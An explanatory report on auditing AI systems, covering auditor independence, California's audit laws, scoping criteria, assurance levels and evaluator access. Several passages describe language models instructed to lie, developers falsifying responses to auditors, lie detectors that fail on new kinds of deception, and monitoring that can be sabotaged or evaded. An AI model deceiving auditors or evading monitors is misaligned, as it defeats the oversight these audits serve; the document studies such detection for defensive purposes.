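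Repeat measurements are a less reliable check on AI reviewers than on pollution auditors. Two engineers can sample the same chimney ten days apart and expect roughly similar results. A review of a hiring tool can be nearly as repeatable, since a second team can recalculate selection rates from the same applications. But two competent teams may disagree about whether a frontier model would help someone build a weapon, and the developer may have changed the model between their tests. In such cases, paying evaluators to agree with a second team could reward conformity more than accuracy.

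There are also far fewer auditors to assign. Brundage and colleagues estimated in January 2026 that only a few hundred people outside the companies worked full-time on evaluating the safety of frontier AI, mostly at a handful of non-profits and government institutes. These organisations specialise in different risks, so a random draw might send a biosecurity team to investigate deception. Evaluators also need time to learn a developer's systems, and for audits of this kind Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments longer than a year. A regulator that wanted to try random assignment would do better to start with hiring tools, because they have more developers and their auditors can be less specialised.

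Reviewers of AI systems may also depend on the auditee's technology. Some now use AI agents to check records and grade outputs, and an agent built on the auditee's own model may miss the same faults as that model. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) cites a study in which nine AI judges from seven model families were equivalent to only about two independent judges. Reviewers should therefore use another company's model and confirm important results by hand or with ordinary software.

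### Who should pay

| Source of payment | Main advantage | Main remaining problem |
|---|---|---|
| The auditee | Easy to arrange, and the company that creates the risk bears the cost | The auditor can lose the client by reporting bad news |
| A levy on the industry, paid into a common pool | No single developer controls an auditor's income | The industry may press for a small levy or a friendly administrator |
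| Public funds | Reviewers need no commercial clients | Governments may want AI investment, or may run the system under review |
| Donors, with no fee from the auditee | The auditee cannot withhold payment | Donors have their own priorities, and evaluators still need access |
| Insurers | An insurer loses money if it underestimates a risk | Harm that never leads to a claim costs the insurer nothing |

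METR has said it takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, although it has accepted free model access and computing credits. Refusing payment removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but philanthropy could hardly pay for a yearly audit of every hiring tool. Public funding can support larger teams. Brundage and colleagues report that the UK AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year.

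They favour closer study of having insurers or regulators pay auditors, and warn that auditors who compete for clients may approve systems without proper scrutiny. They recommend no single model because evidence is scarce. Insurers seem a poor choice for welfare systems, since a claimant who wrongly loses benefits and never appeals creates no loss for an insurer to cover.

A levy comes closest to what worked in Gujarat, provided that an independent body also assigns the auditors. If developers could still choose their own auditors, auditors paid from the levy would have the same reason to be lenient. Where a developer must pay its auditor directly, a fixed fee and a multi-year contract that the developer cannot cancel would reduce the pressure on the auditor to be lenient.

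### Three proposals for independence

The AI Evaluator Forum's September letter sets conditions for evaluators who work inside frontier companies. AI companies should not own or govern these evaluators or do other significant business with them, and no payment or reward should depend on the findings. The letter also calls for funding that evaluators can count on after an unflattering report, because even when a contract fixes the fee for this year's work, everyone can understand that criticism will end the relationship.

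Anthropic's June 2026 framework for regulating advanced AI proposes conditions for evaluators, which the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) quotes. An evaluator should have no financial interest in the developer, and the people involved should be free of "major conflicts of interest". Evaluators should be able to publish their concerns, including any about the developer's conduct during the review, as long as they protect confidential information. The framework also suggests government or pooled funding. But the developer would still engage the evaluator, and people could easily disagree about which conflicts are "major".

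Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose their financial relationships, and they want standard contract terms that make it harder for companies to shop for a lenient auditor. They also propose waiting periods before people move between auditing and industry. Of the three proposals, theirs deals most directly with the choice of auditor, although standard terms would limit that choice less than random assignment would.

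Long waiting periods could exclude the people who best understand the systems, because much of the relevant expertise is inside AI companies. A waiting period that applied only to reviews of a person's former employer would exclude fewer of them. For example, a former OpenAI engineer could still review Google.

### California's two laws

California's governor signed two laws about reviewers on 9 September 2026. SB 813 creates a voluntary mark of expertise, and AB 1405 creates a compulsory register for some auditors. Both leave the audited organisation free to choose and pay its auditor.

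SB 813's final text lets the state's Government Operations Agency designate auditors as "independent verification organizations" if they have shown expertise in assessing AI risks. The agency has until 1 January 2028 to develop the application process and criteria. It must consider whether applicants have skilled staff, manage conflicts of interest and stay free of the assessed company's control. A designated organisation may accept payment from the company it assesses at reasonable market rates, but neither the payment nor its amount may depend on the results.

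The agency must also write procedures for suspending or ending a designation. These must cover:

- failure to follow appropriate standards;
- material misrepresentations in applications, audit reports or required disclosures;
- conflicts of interest that impair independence;
- inadequate documentation;
- conduct that casts reasonable doubt on the organisation's integrity, objectivity or competence;
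- lapses in cybersecurity.

Designated organisations must report each year on their methods and any relevant changes in their governance or funding. But SB 813 does not require anyone to hire one or undergo an audit. The Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* also describes the framework as voluntary. A company might still want an audit because the law makes it relevant, but not conclusive, evidence in court if someone claims that the company's AI caused harm.

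AB 1405 has more force. Under the final text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), nobody may sell or conduct a covered audit from 1 January 2029 without registering with the same agency. A covered audit examines the internal controls, processes or systems that an organisation needs to comply with state law. A journalist's test of a hiring tool would probably fall outside this definition. That exclusion would be useful because few newsrooms would want to register with the state before investigating a company.

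Registration is weaker than a licence. Auditors must describe their services, qualifications and methods, and the agency publishes this information with a notice that the state does not endorse the auditors. The law requires auditors to have competent staff but does not require an exam. Members of the public can report misconduct, and the agency can remove an offender from the register after giving it a chance to respond. Audit firms may not retaliate against employees who report violations to the authorities.

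The conflict-of-interest rules are more specific. A registered auditor may not:

- conduct an audit if a financial, business, employment or other relationship would reasonably be expected to impair its independence, although a reasonable audit fee does not count by itself;
- evaluate systems or controls that it materially designed, built or operated for the auditee;
- assign someone who, in the previous 12 months, worked for the auditee with material responsibility for the subject of the audit.

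Individual auditors may not seek or accept a job with the auditee while they are working on the audit. Earlier drafts extended this ban for 12 months after the audit. Under the final version, an auditor could sign a favourable report and apply to the company days later. This is a serious weakness because the hope of a job can influence a report even if the auditor and the company never discuss one during the audit. Licensed accountants can meet the independence rules by following their own profession's standards instead.

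Auditors must keep their reports and supporting documents for at least 10 years. These records could help a rejected job applicant who discovers years later that an audited tool was biased, if a court or regulator can obtain them.

California's two laws regulate auditors' conduct but barely change their incentives. Unlike the Gujarat experiment, they do not provide for random assignment, central payment or routine repeat tests. They also lack the limit on consecutive audits in Gujarat's original scheme.

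### Is there a profession to register?

The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and two other business groups opposed AB 1405 partly because they thought the bill came too early. In a letter that the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quotes, they called the AI auditing ecosystem "virtually non-existent", without comprehensive standards, rules of professional conduct or enough resources for complex audits. Citizen Portal reports that the Chamber's witness told legislators that a register without clear standards would encourage poor audits and "breed distrust". A company might treat registration as a seal of approval, whatever notice the state publishes.

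The committee's staff drew the opposite conclusion from the letter, arguing that if companies resist audits because nobody has settled who may conduct them and by what standards, the state should start settling those questions. The Transparency Coalition's chief executive called the register "a good first step", and Omidyar Network (2026), a philanthropic investor, supported the two bills as complementary parts of one framework.

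The business groups are largely right about the present state of the profession, but waiting would not improve it, because auditors have little reason to invest in training and common methods until someone demands their work. A public register would at least show who offers audits, what methods they use and whether the state has removed them for misconduct.

The staff's reply was stronger before the legislature amended SB 813. The July version would have created a seven-member commission to write standards for AI audits. The Chamber objected that seven people could not master so many fields, and the final law instead requires the agency to draw on existing standards and consult working groups. Those groups must include engineers from competing AI companies as well as safety experts, so companies facing future audits will help shape the criteria for their auditors. AB 1405 requires auditors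 to follow recognised standards only "to the extent appropriate standards are available". California could therefore open its register in 2029 with little agreement on what a good audit involves.

Registration fees could also keep the profession small. The Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) cites the agency's estimate that an earlier version of the register would cost $5 million to $10 million a year. If 100 auditors registered and their fees covered the lower figure, each would pay $50,000 a year. A large accounting firm could easily afford that, but a small non-profit might drop out.

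### A short test of independence

Ghanem and Al-Bander score reviewers from 0 to 3 according to who controls them. Self-review scores 0, and a second team within the same organisation scores 1. A separate firm that the auditee hires and pays scores 2, as would an auditor under the Illinois law. A reviewer scores 3 if a third party appoints and pays it and it has enforceable rights of access. The scale has no clear place for an unpaid evaluator who works at the auditee's invitation, so a reader may learn more by asking separately who appoints the reviewer, who pays it and what access rights it has.

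Ghanem and Al-Bander let the lowest of their grades determine the overall result, and it makes sense to judge a reviewer's independence the same way. An unpaid reviewer who needs the auditee's permission to publish is not independent in practice.

1. Who chose the reviewer, and could the auditee have picked a more lenient one?
2. Who pays, and could a bad report reduce the fee or cost the reviewer its next contract?
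3. Does the reviewer sell the auditee anything else, or have its staff recently worked there or applied for jobs there?
4. Who decided what to test, and can the reviewer publish its conclusions without the auditee's approval?
5. Could the auditee punish criticism by withdrawing access to its next system?
6. Has anyone independent of both the reviewer and the auditee repeated any of the tests?

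## Setting the scope and criteria

An independent reviewer can still mislead people by testing the wrong thing. For example, a model may read hospital scans accurately while busy doctors ignore its warnings, and a review of the model alone would miss this problem. The reviewer therefore has to decide before testing starts what to examine and which results would count as a failure.

### Model, system or organisation

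The model is the trained software that turns an input into a score, a prediction or a piece of text. The system includes the model, the data feeds, the filters, the screen that displays the score, and the caseworker who reads it. The organisation is the company or agency that decides what to build, test and release.

The model is the easiest of these to test, because a reviewer can run it thousands of times under the same conditions. But many failures start outside the model. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) lists data collection, logging and the connections between subsystems as possible causes, along with users who trust a recommendation too readily. A developer can also change a chatbot's behaviour without altering the model, for example by relaxing a filter or connecting a new tool.

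A review of the whole system can catch these failures but may miss the company's other systems, a mistake that Brundage and colleagues call "portfolio blindness". A developer may control its public chatbot well while its staff use an internal version with wider permissions. It may also secure the public interface but leave the model's weights exposed to thieves, who could then run the model without filters.

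A review of the organisation can reveal these risks, and Brundage and colleagues recommend it for frontier developers. But much of the evidence consists of policies, minutes and interviews, which show little about how a particular product treats an individual. For a welfare or hiring tool, it usually makes more sense to start with the system in use and widen the review if the system's faults suggest a deeper problem.

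Forensic software shows how much the scope of a review matters. US crime laboratories use probabilistic genotyping software to assess whether a suspect's DNA could be part of a mixture from a crime scene. An analyst first estimates how many people contributed to the mixture, and this estimate strongly affects the result. *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (Jin, Asemota and colleagues, 2026) examines five audit reports on one such program, STRmix. Laboratories must complete these audits before using the software in criminal cases.

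Two of the reports describe tests that gave the software the true number of contributors. Those tests left out a common source of error, since analysts can misjudge that number. In a New York audit that used analysts' own estimates, the estimates were too low for 25 of 40 five-person samples, and the software failed to match several true contributors in such samples.

### Few audits test how the parts work together

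In 2018 and 2019, two Boeing 737 MAX 8 aircraft crashed, killing 346 people. Investigators linked the crashes partly to control software that Boeing had updated without adequate review, and partly to pilots' lack of training in countering its errors. Aviation has long required audits of how components, software and crews work together. In *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, Davis, Martin and Moon (2026) looked for similar audits in AI.

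One review screened 4,259 documents and kept 58 that treated the integration of a system as central to the audit. Of these, 65.5% proposed or described an approach instead of applying an existing one (the review's discussion says "over 66%"). Nearly three-quarters relied on internal auditing, and fewer than 5% cited an established standard or certification.

Davis and colleagues sort the audits by where the parts meet:

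- **Between components of one system**, for example when patient records pass into a diagnostic model and a formatting error changes the result.
- **Between a system and its setting**, for example when doctors fit its recommendations into their decisions about which patients to treat first.
- **Between several AI systems**, for example when a language model summarises records and a second model uses the summary to predict a patient's risk.

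Audits covered the connections between AI systems least well. They usually examined the general-purpose model and the product built on it separately, and the two companies involved rarely worked together to trace faults between the model and the product. Some teams also claimed more than they had tested. One said it had audited systems for detecting melanoma but measured only the models' accuracy.

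The searches, run in November 2024, covered mainly academic databases, so the review misses later work and probably many commercial audits. Even so, a reviewer who wants to audit a whole system will find many proposed methods, few of which anyone has tried.

### Turning a duty into a criterion

The second problem with the DNA audits was the wording of ASB 018, the US standard for validating this software, under which laboratories are to "address" and "consider" various matters. Jin and colleagues found that a permissive reader could judge all five audits compliant, even though the audits set no clear limits on when laboratories should stop relying on the software. Three of the audits predate the standard and only one claims to meet it, so the finding shows what the wording allows, not necessarily what an official assessor would accept.

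A criterion needs five parts if two competent reviewers are to reach the same conclusion:

- **Claim:** a statement that could turn out to be false.
- **Evidence:** the records or observations that the reviewer must have.
- **Test:** what the reviewer will do with the evidence.
- **Threshold:** the result that separates a pass from a failure.
- **Date:** the version or period that the conclusion covers.

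The reviewer should set all five before seeing any results. Otherwise a hiring tool that misses a 2% limit might pass because someone decides afterwards that 3% is close enough. Brundage and colleagues recommend pre-registration, a practice from science in which researchers record their questions, measures and criteria for success in advance. They also want auditors to be free to widen the scope if they find something unexpected. A reviewer can do both by reporting the added tests separately from the planned ones.

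Legal duties need to be interpreted before an auditor can test compliance with them. Under the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models, developers must allocate four responsibilities for serious risks: oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) turns this duty into a detailed checklist by considering the ordinary meaning of the words, the surrounding law and the purpose of the rule. An auditor can interpret other duties in the same way and should publish the interpretation so that the auditee and the public can dispute it before testing begins.

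The table applies the five parts to three common duties. The numbers and dates are illustrative.

| Part | "Users are told that AI is used" | "The tool does not disadvantage disabled applicants" | "Serious risks are assessed before release" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | Everyone who contacts a benefits agency's chatbot learns that it is an AI before asking a question | A sign of disability does not cost a qualified applicant a place on the shortlist | The developer tested the final model for every risk in its safety framework before anyone outside the development team used it |
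| Evidence | The reviewer's own recordings of live chats | The tool's decisions on applications that the reviewer supplies | Dated test logs, model version numbers and the record of the release decision |
| Test | Open 300 chats across every channel and language, some with a screen reader | Submit 300 pairs of applications that differ only in a sign of disability, such as a gap for medical treatment | Match each test to the released version, compare the dates and rerun a sample |
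| Threshold | The notice appears every time | The sign of disability costs no applicant a place | No missing or late tests, and reruns agree within a margin set in advance |
| Date | The live service from 1 to 14 March 2027 | The version in use on 1 March 2027 | Every model first used in 2027 |

The chatbot criterion matches the AI Act's requirement to disclose AI interactions, which took effect on 2 August 2026 (Mills, 2026, *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*). But "AI is used" can also mean that a hidden score influenced a claimant's payment. Even a perfect chatbot notice would not disclose that score, so the reviewer would need another criterion for it.

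In the hiring example, the threshold determines how many pairs the reviewer needs. If 300 randomly chosen pairs produce no failures, the reviewer can be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below about 1%. If only 30 pairs are tested and none fail, the true rate could still be nearly 10% at the same confidence level. This calculation assumes that the tool always gives the same answer to the same application.

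Testing with matched applications also misses people who never reach the scoring stage, such as a blind applicant whose screen reader cannot open a timed test. The reviewer therefore needs a separate criterion for whether disabled applicants can finish the process and get the adjustments they request. The reviewer also has to choose how to measure fairness between groups.

In the release example, the definition of "release" matters most. If it means public launch, a developer could use an untested model inside the company for months and still meet the criterion. The criterion in the table instead counts from the first use outside the development team, because an internal model can also cause harm. Tests done on time can still be poor, so the reviewer also needs criteria for their quality.

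### AI Assurance Levels

Reviewers must also decide how much to take on trust. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for audits of frontier developers. The level describes how confident an auditor can be in a conclusion, including one that the company's safeguards are poor.

| Level | Typical duration | What the auditor needs | What it supports | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
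| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Black-box access to several versions, some internal information and the company's written statements | No glaring faults appeared in one system | Gaps between documents and practice; hidden systems |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Partial access to internals, samples of training logs, safety documents, incident records and staff interviews | Practice matched policy in the areas sampled, and the auditor could reproduce some company tests | Faults outside the sample; sophisticated fraud |
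| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box access to all models, continuous monitoring and authority to examine any decision | Most concealment and corner-cutting would come to light | Sabotaged monitoring or collusion |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records, hardware checks and unannounced inspections by several teams | The conclusion holds even if the company tries hard to deceive | Entirely new methods of evasion |

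The largest change comes between AAL-2 and AAL-3. Auditors mainly find mistakes and negligence at the first two levels, and from AAL-3 they also look for deliberate deception. An AAL-1 report therefore offers little reassurance to someone who suspects a company of hiding a dangerous model.

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. They estimate, with great uncertainty, that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more. The upper levels could cost several million dollars a year. In January 2026 they thought AAL-3 might become feasible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, if major investment began soon.

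A high level of assurance does not make up for a weak criterion. An auditor could spend three years confirming beyond doubt that a company holds its monthly safety meeting and still not know whether the meetings improve safety. The assurance scale suits frontier developers better than welfare agencies, which seldom need hardware inspections. But a reviewer of a welfare tool can still state which of the agency's claims it checked and which it accepted without checking.

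### Where criteria come from

Statutes have the most authority because the auditee cannot opt out of them. But they are often too general to test directly, and they may leave out the harm that matters most. New York City's Local Law 144, for example, requires some hiring tools to be audited for bias by sex, race and ethnicity, but not disability.

The AI Risk Management Framework, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) first published in 2023, is voluntary. It divides risk management into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. A reviewer can use it to draw up questions, but it does not set an acceptable error rate for a benefits system.

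ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for an organisation's AI management system, meaning its policies, roles and procedures for managing AI. A companion standard, ISO/IEC 42006, sets requirements for the bodies that certify organisations against it. A competent certifier makes a certificate more reliable, but the certificate still covers how the organisation manages AI, not its AI products.

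The European Commission considered whether ISO/IEC 42001 could satisfy Article 17 of the AI Act, which requires developers of high-risk systems to have a quality management system. It rejected the standard because the two texts differ fundamentally in their aims and concept of risk. ISO defines risk broadly, as the effect of uncertainty, whereas the Act defines it by the probability and severity of harm.

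European harmonised standards carry more legal weight. The Commission requests them from European standards organisations. Once it cites a standard in the EU's Official Journal, a developer who follows that standard is presumed to meet the legal requirements it covers. CEN and CENELEC are drafting the standards for the AI Act and have published the first, EN 18286, on quality management. It became applicable on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert (2026).

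Other standards in the set were less advanced. In May, CEN and CENELEC sent the draft in their *AI Risk Management* (2026) to members for comment. A cybersecurity standard reached the same stage that month, and iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282* lists its publication date as January 2027. A reviewer can use EN 18286 to support a conclusion about a developer's quality management under Article 17, but not about whether the developer's hiring tool is accurate or fair.

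A company's own promises are often the easiest criteria to apply, since the company cannot easily call them unreasonable. But the company chose the wording and can usually change it. Brundage and colleagues compared the policies of seven large developers with recent laws. They found that the policies only partly covered emergent social harms, such as emotional dependence on a chatbot, and that California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act did not cover them at all. A reviewer should hold companies to their promises and add criteria for known harms that neither the promises nor the law covers.

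### How scoping goes wrong

An auditee can avoid a bad result by keeping its riskiest use out of the review. Jin and colleagues cite research showing that Local Law 144 gives companies wide discretion over whether their tools need an audit. Limits on evidence can have a similar effect, as the single week of data in the Hugging Face investigation suggests.

There can be good reasons to exclude a system from a review. Researchers who audited the hiring platform Pymetrics examined only one product because they lacked access to the others, and they stated what they had left out. Before agreeing to a scope, a reviewer should ask for a list of every system and use, then record who requested each exclusion and why. If an agency uses one score both to schedule appointments and to stop payments, a review of only the appointments should not have a title that suggests it covers both uses.

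Reviewers can also accept paperwork in place of results. None of the DNA laboratories stated the range of samples they intended to analyse, yet general wording about fitness for purpose satisfied a permissive reading of the standard. One New York report claimed that a "trained analyst" would notice and correct the software's errors, but it described no test of whether analysts could. Reviewers should pair each criterion about a safeguard with one that measures whether the safeguard works.

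The people a system affects may have no say in what counts as harm. Adan and colleagues distinguish setting an evaluation's framework, including its definition of harm and its metrics, from contributing tasks or data within a framework that others have set. Kenya's role in the joint test of AI agents was of the second kind.

European standard-setting has drawn similar complaints. Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group, argued that a few large companies dominated the drafting of AI standards. The Commission replied that civil society groups, public authorities, academics and independent experts made up more than half of the drafting committee's experts in a 2025 survey. That total combines people with very different interests, and outsiders cannot easily check it because the committee's online platform shows only which national standards body appointed each expert. The European Ombudsman's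 *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026) found no maladministration but encouraged the Commission to press for more openness.

Timing can also limit public influence. Under the fast-track procedure in CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), a draft that does well in consultation can skip the formal vote, and the drafters then address comments in the next version. If a disability group identified a serious gap, companies could still rely on the first version before the gap was fixed.

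A single review can repeat this mistake on a smaller scale. If disabled people only try out the finished test, they may discover too late that it ignores the barrier that stopped them from applying. The reviewer should consult them while the claim and threshold can still be changed, and explain why they reject any suggestion.

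## Getting access to models, data and staff

A reviewer with precise criteria still needs evidence, which the auditee usually holds. Unless a law compels disclosure, the reviewer has to negotiate for access.

### Levels of access

Reviewers usually describe access to a model as black-box, grey-box or white-box. Black-box access lets them see only outputs. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's workings, such as the probability it gave to each possible word. White-box access includes the weights and intermediate calculations. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a paper for the British defence institute RUSI, also counts training data and development documents as white-box access. It is safer to request the data and documents separately from access to the model, because a company can easily grant one and refuse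 the other.

| Access | What the reviewer can find out | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | Whether matched applicants get different results, or a chatbot gives dangerous instructions | Why this happens, and whether the answers came from the live system |
| Scores and probabilities | How close a rejected applicant came to the cut-off | How the model reached the score |
| Weights and intermediate calculations | Whether activity inside the model shows signs of deception; how the model behaves without its filters | What staff and users do with the outputs |
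| Training data | Whether the data leave out or mislabel a group; whether they include the test questions | How the finished system behaves |
| Logs | What the system did to real people, and how often staff overruled it | Anything the auditee did not record or has deleted |
| Internal documents | What the auditee knew, when it knew it and who accepted the risk | Whether staff followed the documents |
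| Interviews | How people really use the system, and doubts that nobody wrote down | How common a reported problem is |

Reviewers who read internal documents can reach a different conclusion without any new test. In its public Risk Report of August 2026, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not doubled the pace. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version that METR read, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just short of double and the company thought it plausible that the true figure was higher. Readers of the public version could not have seen how close the estimate was to double. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but concludes that those models had plausibly already crossed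 an early warning threshold.

### How much access an audit needs

In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) compared the benefit to an auditor of deeper access with that of more queries or more computing power. They built simulated auditors, small neural networks that received what a human auditor might see and gave a verdict. They trained and tested these networks on three tasks, with many combinations of the three resources, and ran each combination 64 times to separate real effects from chance.

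The auditor's access increased in steps. At the lowest level, the auditor saw only the model's answer, and at the next it also saw the score or probabilities behind the answer. After that, it saw the model's hidden layers (the stages of calculation between input and output), starting with the layer nearest the output. Data meant the number of queries, and computing power meant the number of parameters (adjustable values) in the auditor's own network.

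Goyal and colleagues trained 1,650 small models on artificial data, making some fairer than others. An auditor had to estimate the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups. It used between 4 and 100 queries for each estimate, and its network had between 500 and 200,000 parameters.

More queries reduced the average error in estimating the fairness gap by 4 to 10 percentage points when the auditor's network had at least 10,000 parameters. A larger network reduced the error by 2 to 10 points, depending on the number of queries, and deeper access to the model reduced it by only 1 to 3 points. This makes sense because a fairness gap is a difference between two averages of the model's outputs, so an auditor who sees enough outputs has little need to examine the model's internals.

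The number of queries a reviewer can run limits how precisely they can measure whether a hiring tool treats groups differently. Suppose the tool shortlists about half of each group, and the reviewer compares the two rates. The margin of error on the difference is about 20 percentage points either way with 50 randomly chosen applications per group, and about two points with 5,000. A vendor that opens up its model but allows only 100 queries therefore withholds what the reviewer most needs, which is enough queries to detect smaller differences.

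**Detecting falsified responses.** A dishonest developer could answer an auditor's query with the model's response to a different input. To simulate this, Goyal and colleagues trained 1,500 small models and chose substitute inputs that reversed the model's decision while keeping its confidence about the same. The auditor could make 1 to 1,400 queries per model and used a network of 500 to 100,000 parameters.

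The auditor's score was its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that it rates a randomly chosen falsified response as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

An auditor that saw only predictions scored about 0.50, however many queries or parameters it had. Averaged over the other settings, access to the model's raw score added 0.08, and the hidden layer nearest the output added 0.06. The middle layer added almost nothing, but the layer nearest the input added another 0.05, probably because it retained more information about the model's actual input. With all this access, the average was still only about 0.7, though that includes auditors with very few queries. Extra queries helped up to about 100 per model, and larger networks rarely helped.

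To test lie detection, the researchers used four existing language models with 24 billion to 72 billion parameters: Mistral, Gemma, Llama and Qwen. They gave each model instructions, hidden from the auditor, either to answer truthfully or to deceive the user about whether a statement was true. A reply counted as a lie if the model had been told to deceive and gave a wrong answer about a statement that it otherwise judged correctly. The auditor had 100 to 3,000 transcripts and a network of 1,200 to 30,000 parameters.

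Access to the hidden layer nearest the output raised the auditor's AUROC by 0.13 on average, and each further layer added 0.01 or less. With one hidden layer and 100 transcripts, the auditor scored 0.92, slightly above the 0.90 it scored with 3,000 transcripts and no hidden layers. With one layer and 3,000 transcripts, it scored 0.98. A network 25 times larger added at most 0.035 when the auditor had all 3,000 transcripts.

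From the reply text alone, the auditor scored 0.91 on Gemma but 0.78 on Mistral. On Mistral, unlike on the other models, deeper layers continued to help and extra transcripts could make up for missing access. An access rule based on tests of one model may therefore be wrong for another.

Goyal and colleagues then tested the lie detectors on three kinds of lie they had not been trained on. In the first, a model denied knowing something when the user stated a harmful purpose. In the second, it chose a different answer under pressure than in neutral conditions. In the third, it contradicted its established description of itself. With full access and all the data, the detectors' average score fell from 0.99 on the familiar kind of lie to 0.67 on the new kinds.

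The detectors for Llama and Mistral did no better than chance on answers changed under pressure. More transcripts usually made the results on new lies slightly worse, and so did deeper access for some lies. The detectors may have learned to recognise the effects of an instruction to lie, which would not help them with a model that lies for another reason.

A high AUROC can be misleading when lies are rare. Suppose a detector catches 90% of lies and wrongly flags 5% of honest replies. Among 10,000 replies that include ten lies, it would flag nine lies and about 500 honest replies. The reviewer would need some other way to tell them apart.

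The experiments have other limits. The models in the fairness and falsification tasks used only five inputs and artificial data, while a hiring tool may use hundreds of inputs from messy records. The simulated auditors learned from examples with known answers, which a real reviewer rarely has. A better method might also achieve more with the same resources. The general pattern is more useful than the exact figures, especially for fairness, where there is a simple reason to expect that pattern.

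A reviewer of a hiring or welfare tool can use this pattern in negotiations and trade access to the model's internals for thousands of queries. But the falsification results suggest the reviewer should also demand proof that the answers come from the live system. Submitting tests through ordinary customer accounts would help, because the auditee would not know which cases were tests. For a frontier model suspected of deception, the reviewer should insist on access to at least the hidden layer nearest the output, which is much less sensitive than the full weights.

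### Promises of embedded evaluation

Embedded evaluators can combine several levels of access and follow up on what they find. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that every frontier company give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" (quoted in Gyges 2026, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*). The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess its training processes as well as its finished models. Amodei committed Anthropic to this immediately, and Sam Altman soon made a similar pledge for OpenAI.

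On 29 September six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI (Hiscott and Hendrycks 2026, *AISN #83*). *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) describes a four-point plan focused on independent audits and strong internal controls. The Accord is voluntary, and President Trump told reporters, "They're going to be policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*).

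According to Anthropic, the Accord commits companies to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators. This is a weaker promise than employee-like access. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that the signatories are to hire their auditors by 31 December and have set January dates for control standards and board reviews. A company might meet the December deadline by hiring a firm to read selected documents for a few weeks.

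### Access granted so far

Anthropic's arrangement with METR comes closest to the September promises. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the company gave the METR employees their own equipment and workspace. A Japanese news report by Akinai (2026) adds that they have nearly the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk-assessment team, and that Anthropic cannot veto publication of METR's risk analysis.

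METR had worked under much weaker terms shortly before. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based solely on the company's internal report. Anthropic could have redacted the review or stopped its publication, but did neither.

Better access has not yet given the public much more evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states METR's main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR had the right to disclose the redaction, and it listed the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know what kind of evidence is missing, but they have to trust METR's judgment about what it shows.

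OpenAI announced its agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce on 16 November. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, by Transluce, a non-profit laboratory that studies how AI models behave, gives the most detailed public terms. Transluce's staff will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's own tests for deception, manipulation and similar behaviour. They can ask for more access during the review, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. OpenAI must also approve the staff Transluce sends. Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's.

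The table compares the arrangements with the pledges of employee-like access that both chief executives made in September.

| Arrangement | Access granted | Control over publication |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and METR | Internal tools, nearly on the level of the company's own risk team | Anthropic can redact non-public information; METR can disclose that it did so and whether important findings depended on it |
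| OpenAI and Apollo Research | Selected models, training data, monitoring records and approved staff | OpenAI can ask to redact confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable |
| OpenAI and METR | Samples from OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, within which METR sets its own priorities | OpenAI redacts confidential information before publication |
| OpenAI and Transluce | A handful of models, selected internal tests, past transcripts and safety documents | Transluce can publish nothing about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
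| OpenAI and Goodfire | Model internals, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers monitor and correct training | Goodfire will publish findings as the work progresses |

The ban on publishing results about internal models is the most damaging of these restrictions. Companies often use their newest models internally for months before release, so Transluce could find a serious problem in one and be unable to tell the public. The full findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which is better than sending them only to the managers responsible for the models. Goodfire's work is useful too, but Mowshowitz thinks it looks much like contract work for OpenAI.

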